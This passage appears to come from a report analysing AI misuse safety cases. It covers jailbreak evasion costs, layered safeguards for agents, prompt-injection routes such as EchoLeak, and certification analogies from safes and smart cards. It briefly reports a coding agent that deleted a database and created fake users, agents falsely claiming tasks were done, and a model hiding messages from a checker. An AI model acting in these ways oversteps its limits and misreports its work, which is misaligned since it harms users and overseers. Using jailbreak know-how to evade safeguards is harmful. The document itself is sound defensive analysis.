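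The invented example shows why a quick repair works. If the provider fixes the published jailbreak after four weeks, an attacker with a 12-week project gets only four weeks of help, too little for any chance of success. Finding a new jailbreak would take ten weeks, and only eight are left. If the repair takes twelve weeks, an attacker who started on the day of publication finishes the project with a 2% chance of success. An attacker who expected the repair might try to collect twelve weeks' worth of answers in the first four, but the sixth assumption excludes this.

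The simulation also assumes that a jailbroken model is as capable as an unguarded one. This assumption is cautious and probably close to the truth for the newest models, since Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that more capable models lose less ability when jailbroken.

Repairs depend on the provider learning of a jailbreak and acting on it. xAI's automated reply to a report of a universal jailbreak in 2025 suggests that a month can easily pass before the provider acts. The provider may never learn of a jailbreak that a small group keeps secret, unless its own red team also finds it. Restricting access is the last resort, but it is quick. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours when the American government ordered restrictions in June, though this left customers without the model.

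### Patient groups and quick harms

Finding a universal jailbreak takes a fixed amount of work, so it takes up a smaller share of a larger project. For a lone attacker with 50 weeks to spend, ten weeks of evasion is a fifth of the total. For ten people with 50 weeks each, the same ten weeks is a fiftieth, because one of them can find the jailbreak for all ten. Similarly, a rich attacker can hire someone to find it.

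The safety case leaves such groups out. It claims that the assistant can add significantly to the risk only by helping novices, based on experts' reading of the capability tests. The exclusion is partly reasonable, because a government laboratory already has most of the knowledge that a model could offer, so the model would save it little time. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that the large developers likewise said their models might substantially help extremists, but not states, to make biological weapons. A well-funded group of amateurs is a harder case, because it could save as much time as the novices and afford the break much more easily.

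The argument also weakens when an attacker needs only a few answers. AISI got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking within a few hours. If one such answer saved an attacker 29 weeks, the few hours needed to get it would be no obstacle. Clymer and colleagues say this kind of safety case is difficult to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm. They also leave open how to handle harms that take only days, for which a repair within a month would come too late. Their method suits slow projects with many steps, such as an amateur's attempt to make a pathogen, better than it suits hacking.

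### Attackers who switch models

An attacker who fails with one model can try another. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of a break varied more than a hundredfold between leading models, and warned that terrorists could "shop around". The model that is cheapest to break won't always be the best choice, because it may be less useful. A sensible attacker would compare the time each model saves with the time needed to get past its safeguards.

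In the example, the guarded model saves the patient attackers 29 weeks, but they spend 10 getting past its safeguards, for a net gain of 19. They would instead choose a weaker model that saved them only 20 weeks if it had no safeguards. The guarded model would then add no risk, although the attackers would be better off than before. This situation is realistic because many developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes these models as largely lacking the safeguards that companies add around a deployed model, and nobody can fix every copy centrally.

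In the paper, R_none is the risk with no AI assistant deployed. A provider could argue that it should instead be the risk with only the provider's own model removed and all its competitors' models still available. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models without safeguards. If either withdrew, attackers would use the other, so each company could correctly calculate that its own model adds no risk. But together the two models raise expected successes from 0.2 to 0.8. A safety case that uses the second baseline shows only that the provider's model adds no risk beyond what competitors' models already create, and the provider should say so.

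Developers have written this reasoning into their policies. The AI Lab Watch post quotes a clause from OpenAI's framework that lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind said its measures would be effective for society only if the whole industry provided similar protection. Anthropic's policy at the time had a comparable clause, but the company has since rewritten the policy.

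Weak competitors don't make safeguards pointless, though. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of open models whose safeguards a skilled user can remove. Such safeguards can still be worthwhile if they deter enough opportunistic users to outweigh the nuisance to people doing defensive work. The 12-week attackers in the example are opportunistic in this sense, since eight weeks of trouble is enough to defeat them.

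Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can cause harm by combining models that each behave safely, so testing one model at a time can miss some risks.

### Whether safety belongs to a model

Some critics think that a cost to break measures the wrong thing. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a harmful website. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. Because the model has no access to the website, it could only avoid writing phishing emails by refusing to write emails at all.

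Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would ask concern general biology, and the hardest steps take place in a laboratory. To be sure of not helping, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as in email scanners, and red teams to give early warning of new dangers. The exceptions, where they want defences in the model itself, include images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful however they are used.

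In the uplift model, misuse that needs no jailbreak has an evasion time of zero. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting testers phrase requests innocently, so such a weakness should show up as a very low E(r). Fixing it is harder than detecting it. For Fable 5, Anthropic sent many biology requests to an older model, accepting that this would annoy honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that safeguards inside a model would refuse innocent requests and miss harmful ones, though they acknowledge that a blanket refusal is sometimes worthwhile, as with nude images.

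Their claim that a model adds little for would-be bioterrorists has held up less well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' performance substantially, often to expert level, and that the models' safeguards did little to hinder them. The tasks were done on a computer, so laboratory work may still be an obstacle.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements for either side don't help. The uplift model supports this view. E(r) depends on the model and its safeguards, but the number of attackers, their patience and the damage they could do depend on the outside world, so the same ten weeks could be ample protection against one harm and useless against another.

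*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) draws a similar line between "upstream" work on models and "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in the context of use. An integrator, which is downstream, can't repeat the provider's calculation because it doesn't know how many people want to build a weapon, but it can ask whether its product makes the provider's E(r) shorter. In the example, suppose an integrator's product reduces the time evasion takes from ten weeks to three, and every attacker moves to it. Expected successes rise from 0.4 to about 0.66 a year, and the integrator is responsible for the increase.

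This could happen without any mistake in the product's instructions. Part of the evasion time in the safety case comes from bans and identity checks. A public help service that doesn't require a login has no accounts to ban, so its users wouldn't face that delay. The integrator would have to make up for the lost delay, for example by limiting what the assistant will discuss.

### Later uses and criticism

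Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite the paper among attempts to put numbers on safety cases. They caution that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. The misuse safety case has about ten supporting claims with their own evidence. If these were independent and a developer were 95% sure of each, it could be only about 60% sure that all ten were true. To be 99% sure of all ten, it would need to be 99.9% sure of each. One false claim wouldn't necessarily push the risk over the threshold, because the developer has made cautious choices throughout, but the calculation shows how much the case depends on those choices.

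The SaferAI method estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage, first without AI and then with it. Experts give a range for every quantity, and a simulation combines the ranges into a distribution of outcomes. Unlike the uplift model, this method allows AI to change the number of attempts. Its results are only as accurate as the experts' estimates, and there are few recorded harms to check those estimates against.

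A single guess can greatly change the estimated risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), in a separate calculation of the same general kind, estimates that a filtered release of a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $7.9 billion a year in harm if harm without AI is $100 billion, and $78.7 billion if it is $1 trillion. In the uplift model, doubling the number of attempts, a, also doubles the risk. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn that making every guess cautious could burden companies with false alarms.

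Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise frontier AI safety cases in general. In their field, which has long assessed reactors and aircraft, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the machine is retired. They think AI researchers mostly write safety cases for the moment of release and rely on having found no problems in tests. They worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms a decision the company has already made. The misuse safety case partly avoids this criticism because testing continues after release, and the results can force the developer to act. But it starts from a finished model that is already dangerous and treats the safeguards around it as the main concern. It covers decisions such as removing dangerous material from the training data only in an appendix.

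Developers have adopted parts of the approach. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind aims to justify releases with safety cases that show a tolerably low risk of misuse. OpenAI's framework lists red teams' success with given resources among the evidence OpenAI may consider, which is close to an evasion curve. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 25% for proof that its safeguards would be sufficient, because the framework leaves an internal advisory group to make that judgement later.

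## Safety layers for AI agents: combining probabilities and combining attack costs

The safety case of Clymer and colleagues covers one model and the safeguards its developer put around it. An integrator's product usually has more parts, which may include the supplier's model, a filter from another company, the integrator's own rules and several tools. Each part has its own failure rate or cost to break, and the integrator has to work out a figure for the whole product. Failure rates combine by well-known rules, but the result applies only while the inputs resemble those in the tests. Costs to break combine by different rules. For example, a barrier that costs $14,000 to break can be worthless if an attacker can get around it for $300.

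### Three layers around a robot

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out actions, for example by calling other software or moving a machine. Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of protection for such agents. Their main example is a care-home robot that a caregiver asks to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents, bring water to those who need it, and avoid disturbing anyone who is resting.

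The model writes a plan, and before the robot moves, the user layer rejects the plan if it schedules a visit during rest hours or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer then compares the plan with the state of the building. It removes a visit to room 15 if the room is closed for a medical procedure, and sets a speed limit for a badly lit corridor. The functional layer works while the robot moves. It limits the force of the arm that hands over the glass, and stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

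Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The user layer assumes that an authorised person made the request, and guarantees that the plan includes only permitted rooms. The operational layer relies on this and guarantees that the robot stays within the conditions its designers certified. The functional layer relies on those conditions and guarantees that the robot doesn't hit anyone. Engineers have studied probabilistic contracts since at least *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008), so the novelty here is mainly the application to language models.

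Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could replace the three layers, because the information each one needs arrives at a different time. Two runs can start with the same plan but differ in whether room 15 is closed, and a check of the plan alone can't distinguish them. The argument is convincing for a robot, which can't undo a collision, but less so for software whose actions can be reversed, since someone might still repair the damage after a late check.

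They also cite a benchmark on which none of sixteen popular agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents averaged 68.4% for content safety and 30.4% for behaviour safety. They don't present this as proof of their argument, but it is a useful warning to integrators that a supplier's failure rate for text, such as OpenAI's harassment forecast, is probably a poor guide to how a model will behave once it has tools.

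### Combining three failure rates

Suppose each layer does its job in 99% of runs. Each then fails in 1% of runs, so at least one of the three fails in at most 3%, and all three work in at least 97%. This is the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound, which for three layers reads

Pr(all three work) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

The bound holds however the failures are related. All three layers work in 97% of runs if their failures never coincide, 97.03% if they are independent, and 99% if they always coincide. An integrator that doesn't know how the failures are related can therefore use the bound and understate the true figure by at most two percentage points.

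The loss matters more over a long task. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has a 97% chance of passing safely through all the layers, the bound for the whole task is only 40%, compared with about 54% if the steps are independent. An integrator should therefore ask whether a supplier's percentage is for one step or a complete task.

The chain rule gives an exact figure instead of a bound:

Pr(all three work) = Pr(U) × Pr(O | U) × Pr(F | U and O).

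U, O and F stand for the user, operational and functional layers working correctly. Pr(O | U) is the chance that the operational layer works when the user layer has worked. Measuring it requires testing the operational layer on plans that the user layer handled correctly. A supplier that tests its layer separately measures only Pr(O), so an integrator that buys layers from several companies can usually calculate only the bound.

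Bensalem and colleagues test the formulas with rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, which they estimate loosely from published tests. The Fréchet–Bonferroni bound gives 77%. The chain rule gives 85.7% if the user layer removes enough bad plans to raise the later layers' rates to 94% and 96%. A third calculation, which counts how often layers fail together, gives 82.6%. The paper describes the second and third formulas as exact, but their results differ because the two sets of invented inputs describe different systems. If each pair of layers fails together in 2% of runs, as the third calculation assumes, the operational layer's conditional rate is 91.6%, not the 94% used in the chain rule.

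Another of their formulas contains an error that could mislead an integrator. It starts from the 77%, adds back the runs in which pairs of layers fail together, and wrongly presents the result, 83.0%, as a lower limit. The exact figure for the same inputs is 82.6%. The formula gives an upper limit because it leaves out runs in which all three layers fail. It counts each of these runs as a failure three times, once for each layer, then subtracts it three times, once for each pair. Adding back only two-thirds of the overlap gives a lower limit of 81%.

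Three 99% layers together score worse than one because each protects against something different, and the robot is safe only if all of them work. With redundant filters, such as three that all look for requests about weapons, a request gets through only if every filter misses it. If each misses 1% of these requests, the three together miss at most 1%, and they miss one in a million if their mistakes are independent. Here, the connection between the failures can change the result by a factor of 10,000. Filters built on the same language model will probably share many mistakes, so an integrator shouldn't claim the smaller figure without testing the filters together.

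A simpler rule is to take the lowest score, which Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* suggests as a cautious way to combine robustness scores. Two models scoring 0.8 and 0.6 would then give a joint system scoring 0.6. But if the scores are the probabilities that each model behaves, and the system needs both to behave, the joint probability is at most 0.6 and could be as low as 0.4.

### An attacker changes the inputs

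Each 99% in the example is an average over test inputs, and an attacker sends different inputs. The Fréchet–Bonferroni bound and the chain rule still hold for the attacker's inputs, but the 99% figures may not. The user layer might work in 99% of an attacker's runs or in none of them.

Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which leading models failed to notice 12.24% of requests outside their assigned job. When testers reworded the requests to deceive them, the models missed 70.72%. If a language model with these rates served as the operational layer, and the other layers stayed at 95% and 92%, the guarantee for ordinary use would be about 75%. Against the reworded requests, all three layers would work at most 29% of the time. This is a rough illustration, because spotting an off-topic request isn't the same as judging whether a building is safe to move around in. The paper assumes a purpose-built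 checker for this layer and sets its rate at 90% for non-adversarial conditions.

An attacker can also target the chain's first assumption, that the request comes from an authorised caregiver. Someone who steals a caregiver's login can send the robot into a resident's room whenever that caregiver is allowed to, without any layer breaking its contract. The functional layer should still prevent a collision, but it can't detect that the robot shouldn't be there.

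Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their paper concentrates on safety and mentions security only briefly. They also list problems that remain even without an attacker.

- **Estimating the rates.** If a layer passes 300 independent tests without a failure, the rule of three supports a rate of 99% with 95% confidence. An agent's steps aren't independent, because each depends on what came before. If 400 tests come from only 20 conversations, they may be worth as little as 20 tests, which would support a failure rate no lower than about 14%. The uncertainties also add up. To be 95% confident about three layers at once, an integrator needs about 98.3% confidence in each, or about 410 independent tests per layer with no failures. Each new version of the model requires new estimates.
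- **Changing conditions.** Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts that weaken in proportion when an assumption fails, so that a small departure causes only a small loss of safety. This requires a way to measure the distance between two situations. Engineers can do this for speeds and times, but nobody has a good measure for the meaning of sentences, where one changed word can reverse an instruction.
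- **Several agents.** The user layer checks a request from one person. When agents send messages to each other, one agent can mislead another without giving any instruction that looks malicious. The authors expect this to require another layer, which would trace each instruction back to a verified person.

They also acknowledge that a layer which blocked every action would pass as safe.

### Letting the attacker choose

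Cryptographers have long defined security against attackers who choose a system's inputs. They first define how the system should behave when nobody interferes with it, then separately define how much an attacker with stated powers can change that behavior. Researchers have begun to apply the same method to language models.

Under the definition for ordinary use, answers must be acceptable with probability at least p for any feasible way of generating requests without tampering with the system. This is stricter than OpenAI's forecast, which covers one population of users. The definition for attackers first specifies an attacker's powers, which might include sending requests and reading the replies, planting text in documents that the model reads, seeing the model's internal numbers, or tampering with its training data. The system is secure if no attacker with those powers and a realistic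 amount of computing can raise the chance of an unacceptable answer to more than ε above the ordinary failure rate, 1 − p.

These definitions make it possible to prove something about modular designs. Suppose one model, the generator, writes answers that must be helpful, and another, the checker, rejects any that would be harmful. If the generator meets its own requirement with p₁ and ε₁, and the checker meets its own with p₂ and ε₂, then

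ordinary failure rate ≤ (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂)

attacker's success rate ≤ (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + ε₁ + ε₂.

With p at 99% and ε at 1% for both parts, the pair fails ordinary users at most 2% of the time and fails against an attacker at most 4% of the time. The proof starts from an attacker who defeats the pair, which requires making either the generator or the checker fail. That attacker could have simulated the other part independently and used the same method against the weak part alone, which the assumptions rule out except with a small probability. The failure probabilities add up as they do for the robot's layers, but the 4% bound covers every attacker with the stated powers, including one who sends the same successful request every time.

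The conditions are demanding:

- Both parts have to be secure on their own. In cryptography, ε depends on mathematical problems that experts have failed to solve for decades. Nobody has anything comparable for a language model. If testers can usually find a universal jailbreak within hours, as AISI did for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards, ε is close to 1 and the sum promises nothing.
- The checker has to resist an attacker who influences what it reads, including the generator's answer. If the checker is also a language model, text that fools the generator may fool the checker too.
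- An empty answer has to count as acceptable when the checker rightly rejects a harmful one. Otherwise the pair can fail although both parts have done their jobs.
- The checker has to understand what the generator writes. A generator that hid a message in innocent-looking text could get it past any checker that didn't know the code.

The result also requires a definite answer to whether a reply is acceptable, and no program can compute that reliably for questions about tax or benefits. It is therefore mainly useful as a design guide, which an integrator can use to decide which properties to require of each part, but it doesn't supply the numbers.

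### Rules for combining costs

An integrator is less likely to have a value for ε than an estimate of the cost to break each part, such as FAR.AI's estimates in dollars or AISI's in hours. A smart card maker is in a similar position when it puts its own software on another company's certified chip. The rules for combining costs follow from what an attacker has to do.

If the attacker has to get past two barriers, the total cost is at least the larger of the two:

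C ≥ max(C₁, C₂).

An attacker who gets past both barriers must have paid to pass the more expensive one. If a model costs at least $14,000 to jailbreak and the filter in front of it costs at least $2,000 to evade, breaking the whole system costs at least $14,000. The integrator can claim $16,000 only if none of the work on one barrier helps with the other, which is hard to show because a disguise that fools the model might also fool the filter.

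Getting past two safety layers together can cost an attacker far more than the sum of their separate costs. Suppose each try costs $2, one disguise in 100 fools the model, and one in 50 fools the filter (invented figures). Breaking the model alone costs $200 on average, and evading the filter alone costs $100. If every disguise that fools the model also fools the filter, getting past both costs $200. If the attacker can solve the two problems separately, it costs $300. If a single disguise has to fool both and the two chances are independent, only one in 5,000 works, and the average cost is $10,000. An integrator that hasn't tested the two layers together can count on only $200.

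If the attacker can choose between two routes, the total cost is set by the cheaper one:

C ≥ min(C₁, C₂).

If the example also had a side route that cost $300 to attack, the product would cost only $300 to break, however strong the filter and the model were. Zhao's suggested rule for robustness, taking the lowest score, is correct here.

These rules treat each cost as a fixed minimum. Littlewood's security function R(e) allows for variation between attackers. For two routes,

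R(e) ≥ R₁(e) + R₂(e) − 1,

which is the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound again. If 95% of attackers fail on the main route at $14,000, and 95% fail on the side route at $300, at least 90% fail to get in by either route for $300. Each further route lowers the percentage, and may lower the price too.

A barrier in front of every route adds more security than the same barrier on one route. Suppose the integrator puts an identity check in front of both routes, and getting past it costs an attacker $500. Breaking the product now costs at least $500, and $800 if the work on the check doesn't help with the side route. Putting the check on the main route alone would not raise the cost of an attack, because attackers could still use the side route.

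The number of attackers also affects which barrier gives more protection. A hundred people can share one $14,000 jailbreak for $140 each, but each of them might have to pay $2,000 to get past an identity check. The identity check is therefore the stronger protection against a group that shares its methods, even though it costs a single attacker one-seventh as much as the jailbreak.

### How an integrator can undo a supplier's figure

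The cost to break that a supplier reports applies only to the product its testers attacked. An integrator can lower that cost without changing the model, often for good commercial reasons.

Account bans are the easiest protection to lose. In the earlier red-team example, replacing five banned accounts raised the attack time from 40 hours to 70. If an integrator sends all its users' requests through one account, the time may fall back to 40 hours, unless the integrator attaches an identifier for each user, as OpenAI allows. Even then, if a banned user can open a new account on the integrator's website in two minutes, five replacements add ten minutes instead of 30 hours. The supplier's 70-hour figure assumes that accounts are hard to replace, which depends on the integrator.

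Many products send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, which can give attackers another route. If a product uses both Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and a user can influence which one answers, the relevant attack cost is FAR.AI's $58 figure for Grok for any harm that Grok can help with, while the $14,200 minimum for Sol still applies to harm that requires Sol's greater ability.

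Tools expose an assistant to attackers whom the supplier's attacker model didn't cover. Once the assistant can read email or web pages, someone without an account can attack it by prompt injection, bypassing any login barrier. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists EchoLeak, a data breach in Microsoft's M365 Copilot with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It was a "zero-click" attack, meaning that the victim didn't have to do anything. An integrator that connects a model to its customers' inboxes needs an estimate of the attack cost for this route, which a supplier's jailbreak test doesn't provide.

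Extra training can weaken the model's own refusals. Ng and colleagues cite experiments in which training on about ten harmless examples weakened a model's safety training by more than 30%. An integrator might train the model further just to teach it a house style, but the supplier's figure would then describe only the original model.

All four changes violate an assumption that the supplier may never have written down. Zhao proposes attaching to each safety claim a record of the conditions under which it was true, such as the software version and the test data, so that a program can check them before a release. An integrator could use the same kind of record for the supplier's attacker model, listing who can send requests, how long a banned user needs to return, which models can answer, and which outside text the model reads. If any item changed, the integrator would need to recheck the cost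 estimate.

### Choosing the users or limiting the damage

An integrator that can choose its users can meet the supplier's assumptions more easily. If only a company's own staff can use an assistant, an outside attacker has to steal a login first, which adds effort to every route that starts with a user's request. Bans work again, because an employee can't simply open another account. The company also knows its users well enough to measure a failure rate on their real requests. But its attacker model has to include dishonest employees, and the login doesn't stop instructions planted in a document that an honest employee opens. GOV.UK Chat can't restrict its users this way, because a government help service has to be open to the public.

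The other approach is to assume that somebody will break the model and to limit what it can then reach. Ng and colleagues call such measures structural and stress that they work "regardless of model behavior". They include sandboxes (closed environments for running programs), cutting off the network, and giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. A rule that blocks every refund above $50 will block a refund of $51 whether the request came from a confused customer or a skilled attacker, provided the programmers wrote it correctly and every payment passes through it. Unlike a 99% success rate on typical requests, this result still holds when an attacker chooses the inputs, so the integrator can use such a rule for both parts of a two-part guarantee.

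For a coding agent, Ng and colleagues suggest a sandbox that has no network access and lets the agent write only to chosen folders. The agent can read files and run tests freely, but a person has to approve deletions, downloads and publication of the code. A monitor watches for suspicious patterns, such as reading a password and then writing to a file, and undoes the agent's changes if it finds one.

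Several such monitors combine easily if they watch separate kinds of event, such as when one limits payments and another limits email. The system then enforces all of their rules. If they watch the same events, they can interfere with each other. For example, one monitor might undo a change that another has already recorded as complete. The designers then have to state what each monitor assumes about the others, and in the worst case the work of verifying the combination grows exponentially with its size.

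Ng and colleagues collected 52 public incidents involving language models and agents. They judged that protections around the model could have prevented 40 of them and reduced the harm in 11. Only one was mainly a problem with the model's own goals. They made these judgments after the event, in support of a position they already held, so the proportions aren't reliable. But individual cases are persuasive. One coding agent deleted a database when nobody was supposed to make changes, then created 4,000 fake users. No attacker was involved, and a rule requiring a person to approve deletions would have prevented the deletion.

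They also want the surrounding software to reject an agent's claim that it has finished a task unless there is evidence a program can check, such as a test result or a payment record. Only two of the twelve agent systems they examined had a documented check of this kind. Such checks would help ordinary customers more than they would hinder attackers, because an agent that wrongly reports a refund as paid does harm even when no one is trying to misuse it.

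Limits on reach also change how high the cost to break needs to be. In an invented example, a jailbreak costs $300 and yields at most one $50 refund, so a thief loses money. With seven accounts, the same jailbreak yields $350, a $50 profit. The integrator therefore needs to limit total refunds as well as each refund, or make new accounts expensive through a charge or check. These measures do not affect someone who only wants an embarrassing screenshot.

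Sandboxes can't contain hazardous uplift that comes from an answer itself. If a model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, blocking its access to files or payments doesn't help, because the harm comes from what the reader learns. A public help service can reduce this risk by letting its assistant answer only from published guidance. A company that sells a biology assistant to laboratories can't restrict answers this way without ruining the product, so it has to check who its customers are.

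## Safes and smart cards: products certified by the effort needed to break them

For decades, manufacturers have sold safes and smart cards with ratings of the effort needed to break them. A safe's rating gives the time burglars would need, while a smart card's combines the time, skill and equipment an attack would take. Insurers and banks rely on these ratings. The smart card industry also has rules for companies that build on another company's certified chip. These rules are the closest working precedent for an AI integrator that relies on a supplier's figure for the effort an attack would take.

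### Fifteen minutes of drilling

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation, rates safes under the standard UL 687, *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (current edition 2011). According to the manufacturer American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two testers attack a TL-15 safe with tools for 15 minutes and a TL-30 safe for 30 minutes. The testers succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches, slightly smaller than a bank card, through the door or front face (Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* gives the same threshold for both classes).

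The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe. Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, calls this "net working time" and notes that a real burglary takes far longer. If a burglar spends a minute clearing debris and changing the bit after every 30 seconds of drilling, 15 minutes of net working time take 45 minutes in total.

TL-15 testers can use common hand tools, lock picks, portable electric tools, grinding points, carbide drills and devices that apply pressure, according to *Safe Burglary Ratings Explained*. Other classes also allow cutting torches or explosives, so a TL-15 rating doesn't measure how long a safe would resist a burglar with a torch. In the attacker contract, M is two people with the listed tools and C is 15 minutes of net working time.

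The protection a rated safe gives also depends on which sides a burglar can reach. UL (2009) lists TL-15 among the classes in which testers attack the door and front face, and a separate class, TL-15X6, in which they attack the body as well. For an ordinary TL-15 safe, American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes* gives a limit of only five minutes for breaking into the body. A jeweller who leaves the safe in the middle of a room therefore gets much less than 15 minutes of protection, because a burglar can attack the body instead of the door. Bolting the safe into a corner makes the back and one side harder to reach.

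Minutes alone can mislead a buyer. ESSA's *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), a paper from the European Security Systems Association, compares two classes of American cash machine that both resist for 15 minutes. Testers use different tools for each, and ESSA estimates that the higher class is at least four times as secure. The European standard for safes, EN 1143-1, deals with this by giving each tool a risk factor c and a basic value BV, which reflects the effort of using the tool and carrying it to the site. In outline, an attack scores

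resistance = (minutes of tool use × c) + BV.

If testers need eight minutes with a tool whose c is 7.5 and whose BV is 20 (invented figures), the attack scores 8 × 7.5 + 20 = 80 resistance units, the figure the manufacturer Wertheim gives for a grade II safe. The attack with the lowest score sets the grade, so strengthening a safe against drills does not raise its grade if a saw already gives a lower score.

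According to ESSA, laboratories usually break in several times faster than real burglars because their staff test safes regularly, study the drawings and get several tries. Clymer and colleagues rely on the same kind of gap between testers and real attackers when they use a red team as a stand-in for novices.

### Who arrives before the time runs out

Any safe will open eventually if nobody interrupts the burglar. ESSA explains that a rating in minutes makes sense because the safe is part of a security system with an alarm, and the customer chooses a rating by the alarm's "intervention time". The safe protects its contents if

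time to detect + time to respond < time to break.

If a sensor reports the attack after two minutes and guards arrive ten minutes later, a TL-15 safe is just good enough. If the guards need 25 minutes, the owner needs at least a TL-30 safe, and perhaps a better one, because a three-minute margin leaves little room for traffic. If the burglar disables the alarm, the rating indicates only how long the break-in will take.

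The owner can measure both times on the left of the inequality by setting off the alarm and waiting. The guarantee is therefore useful even though the manufacturer promises only that breaking the safe will take longer than this delay, not that nobody will break it.

Insurers use the ratings to limit what they cover. Chubbsafes' *Test Procedures* says that an insurer will cover the contents for their correct value only if the safe carries the appropriate grade, and Wertheim lists a private limit of about €65,000 for one of its grades. Insurers can set these limits because they know roughly how much a burglar could take. A stronger safe costs more, so the owner can compare its price with the value of the contents. The harm from a weapon of mass destruction has no such limit, so a similar table for hazardous uplift would need a risk estimate like the one in the misuse safety case.

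### Scoring an attack on a smart card

A smart card, such as a bank card or an electronic passport, contains a chip that keeps secret keys. Nobody guards the card, and a thief can work on it in a laboratory for months, so its makers need a broader measure of security than the minutes an attack takes. They use the Common Criteria, an international standard under which independent laboratories test a product against a written statement of what it protects.

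ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes how laboratories score an attack. They give points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, the number of cards the attacker needs, and equipment. They score each factor once for finding the attack and again for repeating it on another card with written instructions. The table shows how an invented attack would score with ENISA's points.

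| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | 3 | Four days | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Documents under a confidentiality agreement | 2 | Public | 0 |
| Cards needed | 20 | 1 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 14 | | 10 |

The attack scores 24 points. On ENISA's scale, a card resists attackers of "basic" potential if the easiest attack on it scores 16 to 20 points, "enhanced-basic" if it scores 21 to 24, "moderate" if it scores 25 to 30, and "high" if it scores 31 or more. The card in the example resists enhanced-basic attackers and is one point short of moderate.

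These bands correspond to the Common Criteria's five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. A product must resist attackers with basic attack potential at levels 1 and 2, enhanced-basic at level 3, moderate at level 4 and high at level 5. At higher levels, evaluators also search more thoroughly and see more of the design. ENISA expects testing of a new chip at level 5 to take about three person-months. A level 5 certificate therefore means that a competent laboratory spent about that much effort searching and found no workable attack below 31 points. The certificate still rests on a failed search, like FAR.AI's on GPT-5.6 Sol, although the laboratory knew much more about its target than FAR.AI did.

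The points are a compromise among experts and don't convert into money. Equipment costing €150,000 counts as specialised and equipment costing €250,000 as bespoke, a difference of two points in each phase. A committee decided how much weight to give expertise. But every laboratory uses the committee's table to weigh time against skill or tools, so scores from different laboratories are comparable.

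Scoring the two phases separately is probably the most useful idea for AI. ENISA says that people who manage the risk of smart cards need to know how much effort an attack takes to demonstrate and how much it takes once someone has published a script. ENISA assumes the worst case, in which the discoverer shares everything, though rival criminals might not. If an attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, repeating the attack adds no points, so the score can reach 31 only if finding the key scored close to the maximum on all five factors in the table.

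A universal jailbreak is much like a master key, because anyone can reuse it once it is found. Suppose a laboratory used ENISA's table to score the jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that AISI found in six hours, assuming expert testers with ordinary computers and no inside knowledge. Finding it would score one point for time, five for expertise and one for equipment, and repeating it would score two for a computer. The total of nine is far below the 16 needed for any rating. The committee designed the table for chips, so the number means little on its own, but it illustrates why the hours experts spend finding such a jailbreak are weak protection.

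OpenAI left open how to allow for testers who can see inside the defences, and ENISA has a method for this. Card laboratories sometimes use "open samples", cards on which they can run their own test programs. They then score the attack twice. One score estimates the effort for an outsider without the samples, and the other counts the laboratory's own effort plus points for how hard the samples would be to obtain. The lower score normally counts. OpenAI could publish a similar pair of estimates for AISI's jailbreaks, one with the testers' view of the classifiers and one without it.

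How much the length of an attack matters depends on which keys the card holds. ENISA describes a card that holds only its own keys, and the system switches those keys off within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week is then "not practical", because the keys are useless by the time the thief has them. If the card holds keys for the whole system, an attack might be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

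### Building on a certified chip

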